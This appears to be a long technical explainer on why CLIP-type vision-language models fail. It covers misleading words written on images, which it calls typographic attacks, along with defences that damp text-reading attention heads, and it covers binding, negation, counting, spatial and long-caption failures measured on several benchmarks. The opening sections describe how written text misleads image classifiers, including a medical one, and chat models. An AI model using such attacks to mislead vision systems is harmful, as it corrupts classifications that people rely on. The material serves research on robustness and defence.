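CLIP processes written words mostly in a few components of its image encoder. A Vision Transformer has one vector for each image patch and an extra one, the class token, which collects information from the patches and becomes the image embedding. In *Dyslexify* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues wrote wrong category names on ImageNet photographs and trained linear probes on the class token after every layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the written word was scarce in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, a probe could identify the word more than 99% of the time in all five models tested.

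The attention heads copy this information from the patches to the class token. Hufe and colleagues measured what share of each head's attention went to patches with writing, ranked the heads by that share, and switched them off one at a time. They kept a head off if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point.

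The procedure switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and 26 of 576 in the largest. Accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points on ImageNet photographs with wrong names written on them. The procedure also helped a medical model that tells benign skin lesions from malignant ones. Misleading words cut that model's accuracy on one set of images from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%.

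A head can attend to writing without passing on its content. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore examined what each head sends onward. They trained a small network to break each head's output into many features, only a few of which are active for any picture. They then collected the pictures that activated each feature most. For some features, these pictures showed similar things, such as ducks, while for others they had nothing in common except visible writing.

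Liu and colleagues scored each feature by the average cosine similarity between its pictures. They counted heads with unusually low scores for their layer as reading heads, a method that needs no labelled images. Their second score measures how much a feature's activation depends on the patches that contain writing. In the late layers, the two scores mostly identified the same heads.

Damping a reading head means making the class token ignore the patches in that head. Damping the reading heads raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words by 13 to 23 points. Damping the same number of randomly chosen heads changed it by −5 to +8 points on average, depending on the model. The choice of heads therefore matters, although for the largest model the best of 20 random sets did almost as well as the reading heads.

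### The defences compared

Earlier defences did not change the attention heads. Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix that projects CLIP's 512-entry embeddings onto 256 dimensions chosen to discard spelling. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs with unrelated words written on them rose from 33.0% to 40.6%, but accuracy on the ordinary photographs fell from 56.7% to 50.4%. Defense-Prefix, which Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui published in 2023, adds one learned token before the category name in every caption. It needs labelled images for training, but it doesn't change CLIP's image encoder.

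Liu and colleagues compared the later methods on five CLIP-type models trained on LAION. The table gives average accuracy on ordinary photographs and on three sets of pictures with misleading words:

| Method | Ordinary photos | RTA-100 (1,000 pictures) | Disentangling (180) | PAINT (110) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
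| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, heads chosen by picture similarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, heads chosen by dependence on writing | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

The largest gain for any one model was on the Disentangling pictures, where a ViT-H/14 went from 39.4% to 86.2%. That set is small, and the average gains on the other two sets were about 15 points. Hufe and colleagues reported somewhat better results for Dyslexify than the table shows, including 72.2% on PAINT, which is higher than either of Liu and colleagues' methods scored.

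Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by at most 1 point on average, but the largest model lost 3.3 points when the researchers chose heads by picture similarity. They reduced that loss to 0.4 points by damping a head only on pictures where its output was unusually strong, but this weakened the protection by 2 to 6 points on the three test sets.

A simpler defence is to blur any writing in the picture before CLIP processes it. Hufe and colleagues tested this, using text-detection software to find the writing. On ImageNet photographs with wrong names written on them, accuracy was 2 to 11 points higher than with Dyslexify for all five models, and accuracy on ordinary photographs changed by no more than 0.3 points. But the detector has to run on every picture, whereas Dyslexify adds no work once the heads are switched off.

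### What remains unprotected

Even with the best defence in the table, CLIP-type models got about 30% of the RTA-100 pictures wrong. The tests mostly used English words on notes or in added lettering, and Liu and colleagues expect that unusual-looking writing could get past their defence.

Switching off the reading heads also makes the models worse at reading words in pictures, which is sometimes a useful ability. Hufe and colleagues tested their altered models on pictures of single words, with a list of possible words as captions. Accuracy fell by 8 to 30 percentage points, and the smallest model dropped from 55.5% to 25.0% on the shorter lists. They recommend the altered models only where misleading text is a greater danger than the loss of reading. For example, the models would be a poor choice for a shop that searches product photos by brand name.

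Protecting the class token does little for systems that use the patch vectors directly. Many chat models, including LLaVA, pass those vectors to the language model, so written words can still reach it. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), an earlier paper from the same university group as Liu and colleagues, reports substantial gains from adjusting the heads in several chat models' image encoders. Liu and colleagues' version helped less, raising accuracy on questions about pictures with misleading text by about 1 point for Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL and making no clear difference for InternVL3.5. In one comparison, switching off random heads worked as well as switching off the reading heads, except on the hardest questions.

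## Why does CLIP confuse captions that use the same words in a different arrangement?

Suppose a photo shows a black dog next to a white cat, and the candidate captions are "a black dog and a white cat" and "a white dog and a black cat". Both captions mention a dog, a cat, black and white, all of which appear in the photo. The captions differ only in binding, meaning which attribute or role belongs to which object. CLIP often picks the wrong caption in such cases, and on computer-generated scenes it does little better than chance.

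CLIP's text encoder is a Transformer that takes word positions into account, and it produces different embeddings for two captions that use the same words in a different order. But that difference has little effect on the match score, so researchers often compare CLIP to a bag of words, which ignores word order.

### The ARO test

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, measured the problem with ARO (attribution, relation and order), a test with more than 50,000 cases. The attribution and relation parts use photographs from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed annotations of objects, attributes and relations. They chose pairs of objects in which each object filled at least a quarter of the photo's width and height, and cropped the photo around the pair. They then used a template to write a correct caption and a wrong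 one with words swapped. For example, "the horse is eating the grass" becomes "the grass is eating the horse", and a caption describing a crouched cat and an open door becomes one describing an open cat and a crouched door.

CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right caption in 62% of attribute cases, where guessing gives 50%. It averaged 59% across relation types. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up about two thirds of the relation cases, and CLIP was right on 49% of each. BLIP, a model from Salesforce that can process image and text together, reached 88% on attributes but only 56% on verbs such as "eating" and "watching".

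In the third part, the model had to pick a photo's original caption over four scrambled versions of it, such as "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair". CLIP did better than guessing but still chose a scrambled caption about half the time.

### Why a bag of words is enough in training

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the failure to contrastive training. A random batch of web captions rarely contains two with the same words in different arrangements. During training, CLIP must pick the caption of the dog-and-cat photo from among 32,767 others, most of them about something else, so the words "dog" and "cat" are nearly enough to identify it. A model that ignores the arrangement can still reach a low loss.

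A rough calculation shows how little training rewards CLIP for learning arrangement. Suppose an image shows a black dog and a white cat, and one web caption in a million says "a white dog and a black cat". About 3% of batches would contain that swapped caption. In those batches, a model that ignored arrangement would split the probability evenly between the right caption and the swapped one, so its loss for the image would be $\ln 2$, or 0.69, instead of nearly zero. This adds only about 0.02 to the loss averaged over all batches, whereas guessing at random among the captions in a batch gives a loss of 10.4. A perfect model would still learn the difference, because the swapped caption is much less likely to accompany this picture. But a real model has limited capacity and can probably reduce its loss more by learning to recognise another breed of dog.

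To test whether arrangement affects matching, Yuksekgonul and colleagues scrambled the words of every caption in the MS COCO test set and had CLIP search for the caption of each of 5,000 photos. CLIP's top result was correct for 50% of the photos with the original captions and 34% with the scrambled ones. When they shuffled only the nouns and adjectives, which puts attributes on the wrong objects, it was correct for 42%. Cutting the photos into pieces and rearranging the pieces also did little harm to most of the models they tested.

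These results show that a model can match everyday photos and captions fairly well without using word order, but they are only indirect evidence about CLIP's unreleased training data. CLIP also lost about a third of its correct answers when the words were scrambled, whereas a true bag-of-words model would have lost none. Part of that loss may have occurred because the scrambled captions were unlike anything CLIP had trained on. If the explanation is right, adding swapped captions to the training batches as hard negatives should help, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues did raise CLIP's ARO scores this way.

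### Tests that a model can pass without the picture

The higher ARO scores are less impressive than they look. "The grass is eating the horse" is false of any photograph, so a program could reject it without the picture. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tried this with two models that process only text. One, called Vera, estimates how plausible a statement is, and the other checks grammar:

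| Part of ARO | Guessing | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Plausibility model | Grammar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 50% | 61.3% | 82.6% | 58.4% |
| Relations | 50% | 51.1% | 61.7% | 59.6% |
| Word order, MS COCO captions | 20% | 37.1% | 59.8% | 74.3% |
| Word order, Flickr captions | 20% | 47.2% | 63.5% | 76.3% |

CLIP's score for relations is lower here than the 59% above, probably because this score counts every case equally, which gives most of the weight to left and right relations. Across ARO and two similar benchmarks, at least one text-only model beat all 17 CLIP-type models on nine of ten tasks.

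This criticism applies mainly to high scores, since a model can gain points on ARO by learning to mark down odd sentences. It doesn't explain CLIP's low scores, because CLIP did badly even though the wrong captions were often absurd enough to identify from the text alone.

Hsieh and colleagues then built SugarCrepe, a test without these clues. They asked ChatGPT to write wrong captions that were fluent and sensible, and removed any that also fitted the picture. They then measured how much higher each of two text-only models scored the right caption than the wrong one. They sorted the cases into a grid by these two differences and kept equal numbers from each cell and its mirror image, so that for every case in which the text favoured the right caption, there was another in which it favoured the wrong one just as strongly. The text-only models scored almost exactly 50% on the remaining 7,512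 cases.

| How the wrong caption differs | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Best of 17 CLIP-type models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object replaced | 90.9% | 96.9% | 100% |
| One attribute replaced | 80.1% | 88.1% | 99% |
| One relation replaced | 69.2% | 74.8% | 97% |
| An object added | 77.2% | 93.1% | 99% |
| An attribute added | 68.8% | 86.1% | 99% |
| Two objects swapped | 61.4% | 67.5% | 99% |
| Two attributes swapped | 64.0% | 74.9% | 100% |

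Nearly all the models did worst on swaps, and size barely helped with swapped objects. The largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters and 2 billion training pairs, scored 62.2% on them.

SugarCrepe's balancing left one clue, caption length. *Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) reports that always choosing the shorter caption is correct in more than 98% of the cases where the wrong caption has something added. On swaps, this is correct only 51% to 52% of the time, so those cases are more trustworthy.

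Swaps also isolate binding better than replacements do. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Composition Break?*, split long captions into short ones about a single thing, such as "There is a dark brown sofa", and paired each with a version containing one wrong word. CLIP ViT-B/32 picked the right short caption only 69.5% of the time on average, and it did only slightly worse when the same wrong word appeared in the full caption. Most of its errors on replaced words therefore come from failing to recognise the single object, attribute or relation. Such failures can't explain errors on swaps, because both captions name the same things.

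### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model can match photos to captions and captions to photos. Four experts put together its 400 examples, each with two photos and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "people fall on the leaves" and "the leaves fall on people", and each fits a different photo.

Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, so that $s_{00}$ and $s_{11}$ belong to the right pairs. Thrush and colleagues count an example as passed in three ways:

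- Text: each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other, so $s_{00} > s_{01}$ and $s_{11} > s_{10}$.
- Image: each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other, so $s_{00} > s_{10}$ and $s_{11} > s_{01}$.
- Group: the example passes both Text and Image.

If the four scores are random, each of the two Text comparisons succeeds half the time, so the chance level is 25%. It is also 25% for Image. Group requires the two correct pairs to have the two highest of the four scores. There are six ways to choose two scores out of four, so the chance level is one in six, or 16.7%.

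People recruited online scored 89.5% on Text, 88.5% on Image and 85.5% on Group, while CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 31%, 11.25% and 9% in Anudeep and Poddar's recent run. Some of these errors have little to do with binding. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found 19.5% of the examples require complex reasoning and 12.5% contain unusual wording.

### Why the Group score is worse than guessing

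CLIP's Group score of 9% is well below the chance level of 16.7%, which seems odd for a model that at worst ignores the arrangement. Take an example with these similarities:

| | Caption 0 | Caption 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 0 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Image 1 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Each image scores higher with its own caption, so the example passes Text. Caption 0 also scores higher with its own image, at 0.31 against 0.27. But caption 1 scores only 0.28 with its own image and 0.30 with image 0, so the example fails Image and Group.

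Image 0 matches both captions better, with an average similarity of 0.305 compared with 0.275 for image 1. For each image, the right caption scores only 0.01 higher than the wrong one, which is too little to make up the 0.03 difference between the images. This happens easily with captions that share all their words, because their embeddings are nearly the same, so the image that matches one caption better tends to match the other better too. The chance levels assume that the four similarities are unrelated. When one image usually has the higher similarity with both captions, the Image and Group scores fall below chance even though the model has no tendency to choose wrong captions.

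Thrush and colleagues had already seen signs of this. When both photos came from the same photo series, with the same people and similar lighting, CLIP scored 0% on Image. They suggested that most of the models were choosing one photo regardless of the caption.

Anudeep and Poddar found a way to remove the offset between the images. Their method, mean-erasure, takes the average of the two caption embeddings $t_0$ and $t_1$ and removes from each image embedding $v_i$ everything that lies in that direction:

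$$c = \frac{t_0 + t_1}{\lVert t_0 + t_1 \rVert}, \qquad v_i' = v_i - (v_i \cdot c)\,c$$

It then rescales $v_i'$ to length one. The direction $c$ represents what the captions share, such as the people and the leaves. Removing it can't change which caption an image matches better, because both caption embeddings have length one and therefore

$$(t_0 + t_1)\cdot(t_0 - t_1) = \lVert t_0 \rVert^2 - \lVert t_1 \rVert^2 = 0$$

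The shared direction is at right angles to the difference between the captions, so $v_i' \cdot (t_0 - t_1)$ equals $v_i \cdot (t_0 - t_1)$. Before the rescaling, the effect on the scores is to subtract each row's average from that row:

| | Caption 0 | Caption 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 0 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| Image 1 | −0.005 | 0.005 |

Now each caption also scores higher with its own image. Rescaling multiplies each row by a positive number, so it doesn't change the sign of any score. Any example that passes Text will therefore also pass Image and Group, and the new Group score equals the old Text score.

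For CLIP ViT-B/32, Group rose from 9% to 31%, and Image rose from 11.25% to 64.5%. Anudeep and Poddar found similar gains of 21 to 27 points in Group for all five models they tested:

| Model | Text | Image | Group | Group after mean-erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.00% | 11.25% | 9.00% | 31.00% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.25% | 10.50% | 7.25% | 28.25% |
| CLIP-type ViT-B/32, trained on LAION | 35.00% | 11.25% | 8.25% | 35.00% |
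| SigLIP, base size | 33.00% | 13.00% | 10.25% | 33.00% |
| SigLIP SO400M | 37.25% | 16.50% | 12.25% | 37.25% |

Mean-erasure is more useful for diagnosis than as a repair. It needs both candidate captions in advance, and erasing the average of two unrelated captions lowered CLIP's Group score to 7%. The guarantee also fails with three images and three captions, and mean-erasure doesn't change which caption CLIP picks for a single image. But it separates two problems that the Group score combines. The offset between images accounts for the drop from 31% to 9%. In the other 69% of examples, CLIP picks the wrong caption for at least one of the images, and no adjustment that keeps its caption choices can fix those examples.

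Colours seem easier to learn than the mix of roles and relations in Winoground. ColorSwap is a similar test with 300 examples in which the two captions swap colours, as with the dog and the cat. CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right caption for both images in 35.7% of the examples, the same architecture trained on LAION did so in 56.3%, and SigLIP SO400M in 67.3%. The training data therefore matters a good deal for colours, but even the best of these models fails on about a third of the examples.

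### The binding is in both embeddings

When CLIP picks the wrong caption, its embeddings may not record which object has which colour, or they may record it but the match score doesn't use it. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, distinguished between these possibilities using computer-generated scenes of two objects. One set of scenes showed coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, and the other two showed animals with unusual colours or textures, such as a blue elephant and a red lion.

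CLIP ViT-L/14 picked the correct caption over the one with the colours swapped 56% of the time for images of shapes, and 51% and 50% of the time for the two sets of animal images.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the same embeddings. For each kind of object, one probe was trained to predict its colour from the image embedding, and another to predict it from the embedding of the correct caption. The test scenes contained combinations of coloured objects that did not appear in the probes' training scenes.

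| Scenes | Choosing between captions | Probe on image embeddings | Probe on text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 56% | 96% | 100% |
| Animals, attribute tied to position | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| Animals, attribute independent of position | 50% | 95% | 100% |

A probe that could detect which two colours were present, but not which object had which, would be right about half the time. The probes did far better, so both embeddings contain the binding. The third row matters most for the animals because a probe could have used position as a shortcut in the second row's scenes, where the left animal was always blue or grass-textured and the right one always red or stone.

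As a check, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders from scratch to report which colours a scene contained without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for texts. The text score is high enough to suggest that this training didn't remove all the binding information, so the check is less reliable for texts than for images.

Another experiment used scenes crowded with green spheres and red cubes, and half of the scenes also contained one red sphere. A list of the colours and shapes present would be the same with or without the red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time in scenes with up to 35 objects. But when CLIP matched the images to captions that did or didn't mention a red sphere, it did no better than guessing.

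### A linear map that recovers it

If both embeddings contain the binding, the dot product can still miss it when they store it in different directions. Imagine embeddings with three entries, where the first represents the objects and colours present. The image embedding records the binding in its second entry, and the text embedding records it in its third:

- image of a black dog and a white cat: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
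- "a black dog and a white cat": (0.8, 0, 0.6)
- "a white dog and a black cat": (0.8, 0, −0.6)

Both captions have a similarity of 0.64 with the image, because the 0.6 in the image embedding is multiplied by zero in both cases. A linear probe could recover the binding perfectly from either the image embeddings or the text embeddings. Applying a matrix that swaps the second and third entries of the text embeddings raises the right caption's similarity to 1 and lowers the wrong one's to 0.28.

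Koishigarina and colleagues found something close to this in CLIP. The cosine similarity between the weights of the image probes and those of the text probes was only 0.09 to 0.20. They then froze both encoders and trained a matrix $A$ to multiply the text embeddings, so that the score became $v \cdot At$. The training captions included swapped ones as wrong answers. Training $A$ this way raised the similarity of the probe weights to between 0.65 and 0.78, and the accuracy of choosing between the right and swapped captions to between 94% and 97%.

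This is strong evidence that, for simple scenes, the encoders keep the information and the failure lies in how CLIP compares the embeddings. It also fits the explanation from random batches. The encoders can nearly always find the right caption without the binding, so the contrastive loss does little to make them store it in matching directions.

Training the map on MS COCO captions reduced ViT-B/32's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 46%. Training it on 3 million web pairs instead reduced accuracy only to 51%. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that the map becomes specialised for binding and so becomes worse at telling single objects apart.

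### What the synthetic scenes leave open

The evidence is weaker for real photographs. With the map trained on MS COCO, accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps rose from 62% to 74%, similar to the gain Yuksekgonul and colleagues got by retraining the whole model with hard negatives. But a version of the map trained without any swapped captions reached 69%. SugarCrepe's photos and correct captions come from MS COCO, so more than half of the gain may come from adapting to that dataset.

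The map also raised accuracy on ARO's relations from 63% to 82%, but the model could have done this by learning to give implausible captions lower scores. Because of the modality gap, all image embeddings share a direction, and a matrix can use that direction to lower an implausible caption's score whatever the image shows.

Binding is also harder to recover when scenes contain more objects. As the number of objects rose to as many as ten per scene, the accuracy of the image probes fell from about 90% to about 60%, while the text probes stayed above 80%. The image encoder has to group the patches that belong together, whereas the words in a caption are already separate tokens.

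The map doesn't work for colour-object pairs missing from its training data. In the main experiments, "brown cube" could appear in training as long as the full combination, such as a brown cube with a red cylinder, did not. On an older dataset that kept some pairs out of training entirely, the map's accuracy was 1.29%, while fine-tuning all of CLIP had reached 0.25%. The map therefore seems to learn the particular pairs in its training data rather than a general rule for linking colours to objects.

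Anudeep and Poddar trained a small neural network to decide whether an image and caption matched from their CLIP embeddings. It scored 50% to 51.5% on SugarCrepe's swaps, no better than guessing. Their conclusion that the final embeddings offer no way to fix these errors goes too far, because the network trained on only a few hundred photos with swapped captions and had to learn from scratch how to compare two embeddings, whereas the linear map started from CLIP's own comparison and did improve on the same kind of case.

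The image encoder's patch vectors can support better answers than its final embedding. LLaVA, a chat model that uses the patch vectors of a CLIP ViT-L/14, scored 46.75% on Winoground's Text measure when the captions were ranked by how strongly it answered "yes" to each. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 28.25%. Some of the gain may come from LLaVA's language model, which handles sentence structure much better than CLIP's text encoder.

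## How does CLIP handle "not", numbers, positions and long descriptions?

CLIP also does badly with negation, numbers, prepositions and true descriptions that have one false detail added, for related reasons. Like word swaps, these can change what a caption claims while barely changing what it mentions.

### Negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a test with 79,000 examples from photos, videos and medical images. In its multiple-choice part, the model gets a picture and four captions, which follow three patterns: "This image includes A", "This image does not include B" and "This image includes A but not B". The wrong captions either include an object that is absent or exclude one that is present. A language model rewords all the captions to sound more natural.

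CLIP ViT-B/32 chose the right caption for 39.2% of the questions based on MS COCO photos, where guessing gives 25%. Larger models and SigLIP did no better. On VOC2007, a collection of photos of 20 kinds of object, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the true caption named something in the picture, but 3% of the time when it only named something missing.

A result so far below guessing means CLIP systematically prefers the wrong captions. Suppose a photo shows a dog, and two of the options are "This image does not include a cat" and "This image does not include a dog". If CLIP's score depends mostly on which objects a caption mentions, CLIP picks the second because the photo shows a dog. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often made this mistake, choosing a caption that denied an object in the photo.

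The text encoder retains some information about "no". Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, used an easier test in which the two captions name the same thing, such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". CLIP was right about 69% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They then ran the sentence without "no" through the text encoder, replaced one internal vector with its counterpart from the negated sentence, and measured how far the match score moved towards the negated sentence's score. In the early layers, replacing a vector had much effect only at the word "no". Around the fourth layer, a few attention heads passed the information on to later positions, and by the last layers it was in the vector at the end-of-text marker, which becomes the caption's embedding.

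Those heads attended to "no" just as strongly when CLIP got the answer wrong, so they don't explain its errors. The size of the object mattered more, with accuracy at 85% when the object filled at least a tenth of the picture.

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, provide measurements that reconcile the two tests. They ranked MS COCO photos by their similarity to "a X" and to "no X" for many objects X. The rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.94. With the query "no X", a photo without the object outscored a photo with it only 11.2% of the time. Yet adding "not" shifted the caption embeddings of different objects in similar directions, and on the whole in the right one. The shift was just too small. These invented similarities show how that works:

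| | "a dog" | "no dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a dog | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Photo of an empty beach | 0.17 | 0.18 |

CLIP scores each photo higher with its true caption, so it passes tests like the giraffe one. But a search for "no dog" returns the photo with the dog first, because mentioning a dog changes the score by at least 0.07, while adding "no" changes it by only 0.01 or 0.02.

Alhamoud and colleagues blame the training data, since web captions mostly state what a picture contains. To test this, they fine-tuned CLIP on about 30 million captions to which a language model had added true statements about absent objects. Accuracy on the MS COCO questions rose from 39.2% to 47.3%, while fine-tuning on the original captions lowered it to 34.7%. Adding multiple-choice training raised it to 54.4%. But the data may not be the whole cause. When Alshehri and colleagues tested the model with multiple-choice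 training on "no X" queries, it still matched the query to a photo without the object only 12.7% of the time. *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) argues that part of the problem lies in the geometry of the shared space.

Such errors could be dangerous in medicine. Alhamoud and colleagues tested how well two medical models label chest X-rays. Accuracy fell by 15.8 points for one and 33.2 for the other when the models had to choose between a condition and its absence instead of between two conditions.

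### Numbers

CLIP did badly at counting objects in OpenAI's 2021 tests, which used computer-generated scenes. As with word order, contrastive training does little to teach counting, because "dogs in a park" usually identifies a photo nearly as well as "three dogs in a park". In *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), Roni Paiss and co-authors addressed this by fine-tuning CLIP with extra wrong captions in which only the number had changed.

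A more basic question is whether CLIP's image encoder represents "three" in the same way for different kinds of picture. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, compared images of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and rendered spheres. Within each kind, they matched pictures of two with similar pictures of three and subtracted the embeddings. The average difference gives a direction from "two" to "three". They then measured the cosine similarity between that direction and the individual differences, both for the same kind of picture and for the other kinds. The results for CLIP were:

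| Direction learned from | Dots | Fingers | Digits | Spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Fingers | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Digits | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| Spheres | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

Every value is higher than randomly chosen pairs of pictures would give, so CLIP has some general representation of the step from two to three. But its values between different kinds are low, so most of what separates two fingers from three is specific to fingers. SigLIP's values between kinds were higher, from 0.17 to 0.54. A Vision Transformer trained on category labels exceeded the random-pair values for only 4 of the 12 combinations of different kinds.

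The experiment used no captions and covered only this one step, so it doesn't measure how often CLIP picks the right number, but it suggests one reason for the errors. The word "three" has to match pictures of three dogs, three cups and three fingers, and the embeddings of those pictures have little in common for the word to match.

### Positions

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, photographed household objects in controlled arrangements. In one set of four photos, a mug is on a table, under it, to its left and to its right, and almost nothing else changes. They also coaxed a dog onto a table with treats, so that a model couldn't rely on dogs usually being under tables. For each of the 820 photos, the model chooses among four captions that differ only in the preposition.

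People got all of a sample of 100 right. CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 31.0% and the larger ViT-L/14 scored 26.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best of the 18 models on these controlled photos, a version of BLIP fine-tuned to answer questions about images, scored only 47.8%. On two further tests made from existing photo collections, with two captions each, both CLIP models scored between 46.9% and 49.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. CLIP scored a similar 49% on left and right in the ARO test.

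Kamath and colleagues also checked whether the image embeddings represent position in a regular way. For example, they took the embedding of a mug on a table, subtracted that of the mug under the table and added that of a bowl under the table. If "on" and "under" differed in the same way for every object, the result should be closest to the bowl on the table. This happened in 9% of cases, averaged over four CLIP-type models. Guessing among the four bowl photos would give 25%. The score is probably lower than that because the result often stays close to the bowl under the table, whose embedding was added. The same test with colours instead of positions worked in 61% of cases.

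About 0.2% of the captions in LAION's 2 billion pairs contain a spatial word such as "under" or "left of". At that rate, a batch of 32,768 would have about 65 such captions, nearly all about different things, so the model could tell them apart without the preposition. Some of these words are also ambiguous, since "left" can mean the viewer's left or the left of the person in the photo. Others are easy to guess without seeing the image, as in "a house above water". Rarity alone doesn't seem to explain the failure, because further training that gave more weight to captions with prepositions didn't improve the models much.

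### Several objects in one scene

A caption or picture with several objects gets only one embedding, and the objects don't contribute equally to it. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, measured this with rendered scenes of two to five everyday objects, one larger than the rest, and captions such as "pizza and apple and desk". They compared each caption with captions naming a single object and recorded which was closest, then did the same with pictures.

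OpenAI's CLIP matched captions naming four objects most closely to the first object in 50% of cases, the second in 21% and the fourth in 7%. It matched pictures of four objects most closely to the large one in 65% of cases and to each of the small ones in 9% to 17%. The bias was weaker on MS COCO, where real captions were closest to the first object 35% of the time and photos were closest to the largest object 43% of the time. The supplement to *CLIP Under the Microscope* (2025) shows that small objects are hard to identify from the embeddings even without matching. In five-object scenes, linear classifiers trained on the embeddings of CLIP ViT-L/14 identified the large object every time and each small one 15% to 20% of the time. Guessing among the 72 kinds of object would be right about 1% of the time.

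CLIP favours large objects because they cover more image patches, and Abbasi and colleagues confirmed that the class token pays more attention to them. The preference for the first-named object does not seem to come from the text encoder's one-way attention, in which each word can draw only on earlier ones. Abbasi and colleagues first suspected this cause, but a CLIP-type model whose text encoder attends in both directions had the same preference. Two sentence encoders trained only on text favoured the last object.

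Abbasi and colleagues propose that the bias towards the first object named passes from images to text during training. Web captions often name the largest object first, and the image embedding mostly represents that object, so training pulls the text embedding towards it. They found that the first object dominated a caption's embedding more when it was physically large. This evidence for their explanation is indirect, but matching accuracy does fall when a caption lists the same objects in a different order.

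Adding objects to a picture also weakens its match with each one. If an image embedding were an equal blend of $n$ unrelated directions, one per object, its similarity with each would be $1/\sqrt{n}$ of what a single object gets, because the embedding always has length one. Real embeddings don't blend so neatly, but *Is CLIP ideal?* also reports that the more objects a picture contains, the further its embedding lies from the label of any one of them. Beyond six to eight objects, the picture matches those labels only about as well as random noise does. Combining captions has a similar effect. In *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026), averaging the embeddings of several object descriptions into one query cut the share of searches with the right picture in the top ten from 23.0% to 9.4%.

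### Long captions

CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, about three or four sentences, and it makes poor use of the later ones. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) matched photos with the first two sentences of detailed descriptions, which averaged 47 tokens, well within the limit. Putting "This is a photo." in front one to five times adds no information, but it lowered accuracy for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and a copy of CLIP trained on LAION data. For the two SigLIP models, accuracy fell sharply after only one or two repetitions. Swapping the two sentences also hurt all four models, with SigLIP 2 losing the most, at 8.5%.

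Letting the encoder read longer text doesn't remove the bias toward early tokens. Long-CLIP does this by stretching CLIP's position embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place, and training further on long captions. Lavoie and colleagues found that swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered Long-CLIP's search accuracy by 9.7%, and deleting the first sentence lowered it by 17.1%. The swap is better evidence that position matters, because deletion also removes information. In Long-CLIP's last layer, attention was strongest for the earliest tokens and declined steadily after about the tenth.

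They blame the one-sentence summary that people and language models usually put at the start of long captions. CLIP already matches short captions well, so during further training the summary is enough to find the right picture, and using the remaining sentences barely lowers the loss. When they left the summary out of the training captions, the model became less sensitive to sentence order. The bias towards the first-named object may have a similar cause, since short web captions also tend to begin with the main subject.

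### Captions with one false detail

People searching for a photo often add details to a short query, and a wrong detail should make the photo match less well. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, tested this with pairs of captions. One caption was short and true, and the other added a plausible but false detail. For a photo of a log with no zebras, for example, the captions were "a log" and "a log and zebras". They checked every pair against its photo by hand.

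On MS COCO photos, CLIP preferred the true caption to one with a false detail added in only 34.0% of cases, where guessing gives 50%. It was right 40.2% of the time when the false detail was another object and 27.8% when it was a relation, such as a wrong position. The results were similar when a different language model wrote the false details (28.6%) and when the photos came from another collection (36.1%).

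Logically, "A and B" can never be more probable than "A" alone. But CLIP's score isn't the probability that a caption is true. Suppose the embedding of a two-part caption is the sum of the embeddings of its parts, rescaled to length one. If the parts have similarities $s_a$ and $s_b$ with the image, and $c$ is their similarity with each other, the whole caption's score is

$$s = \frac{s_a + s_b}{\sqrt{2 + 2c}}$$

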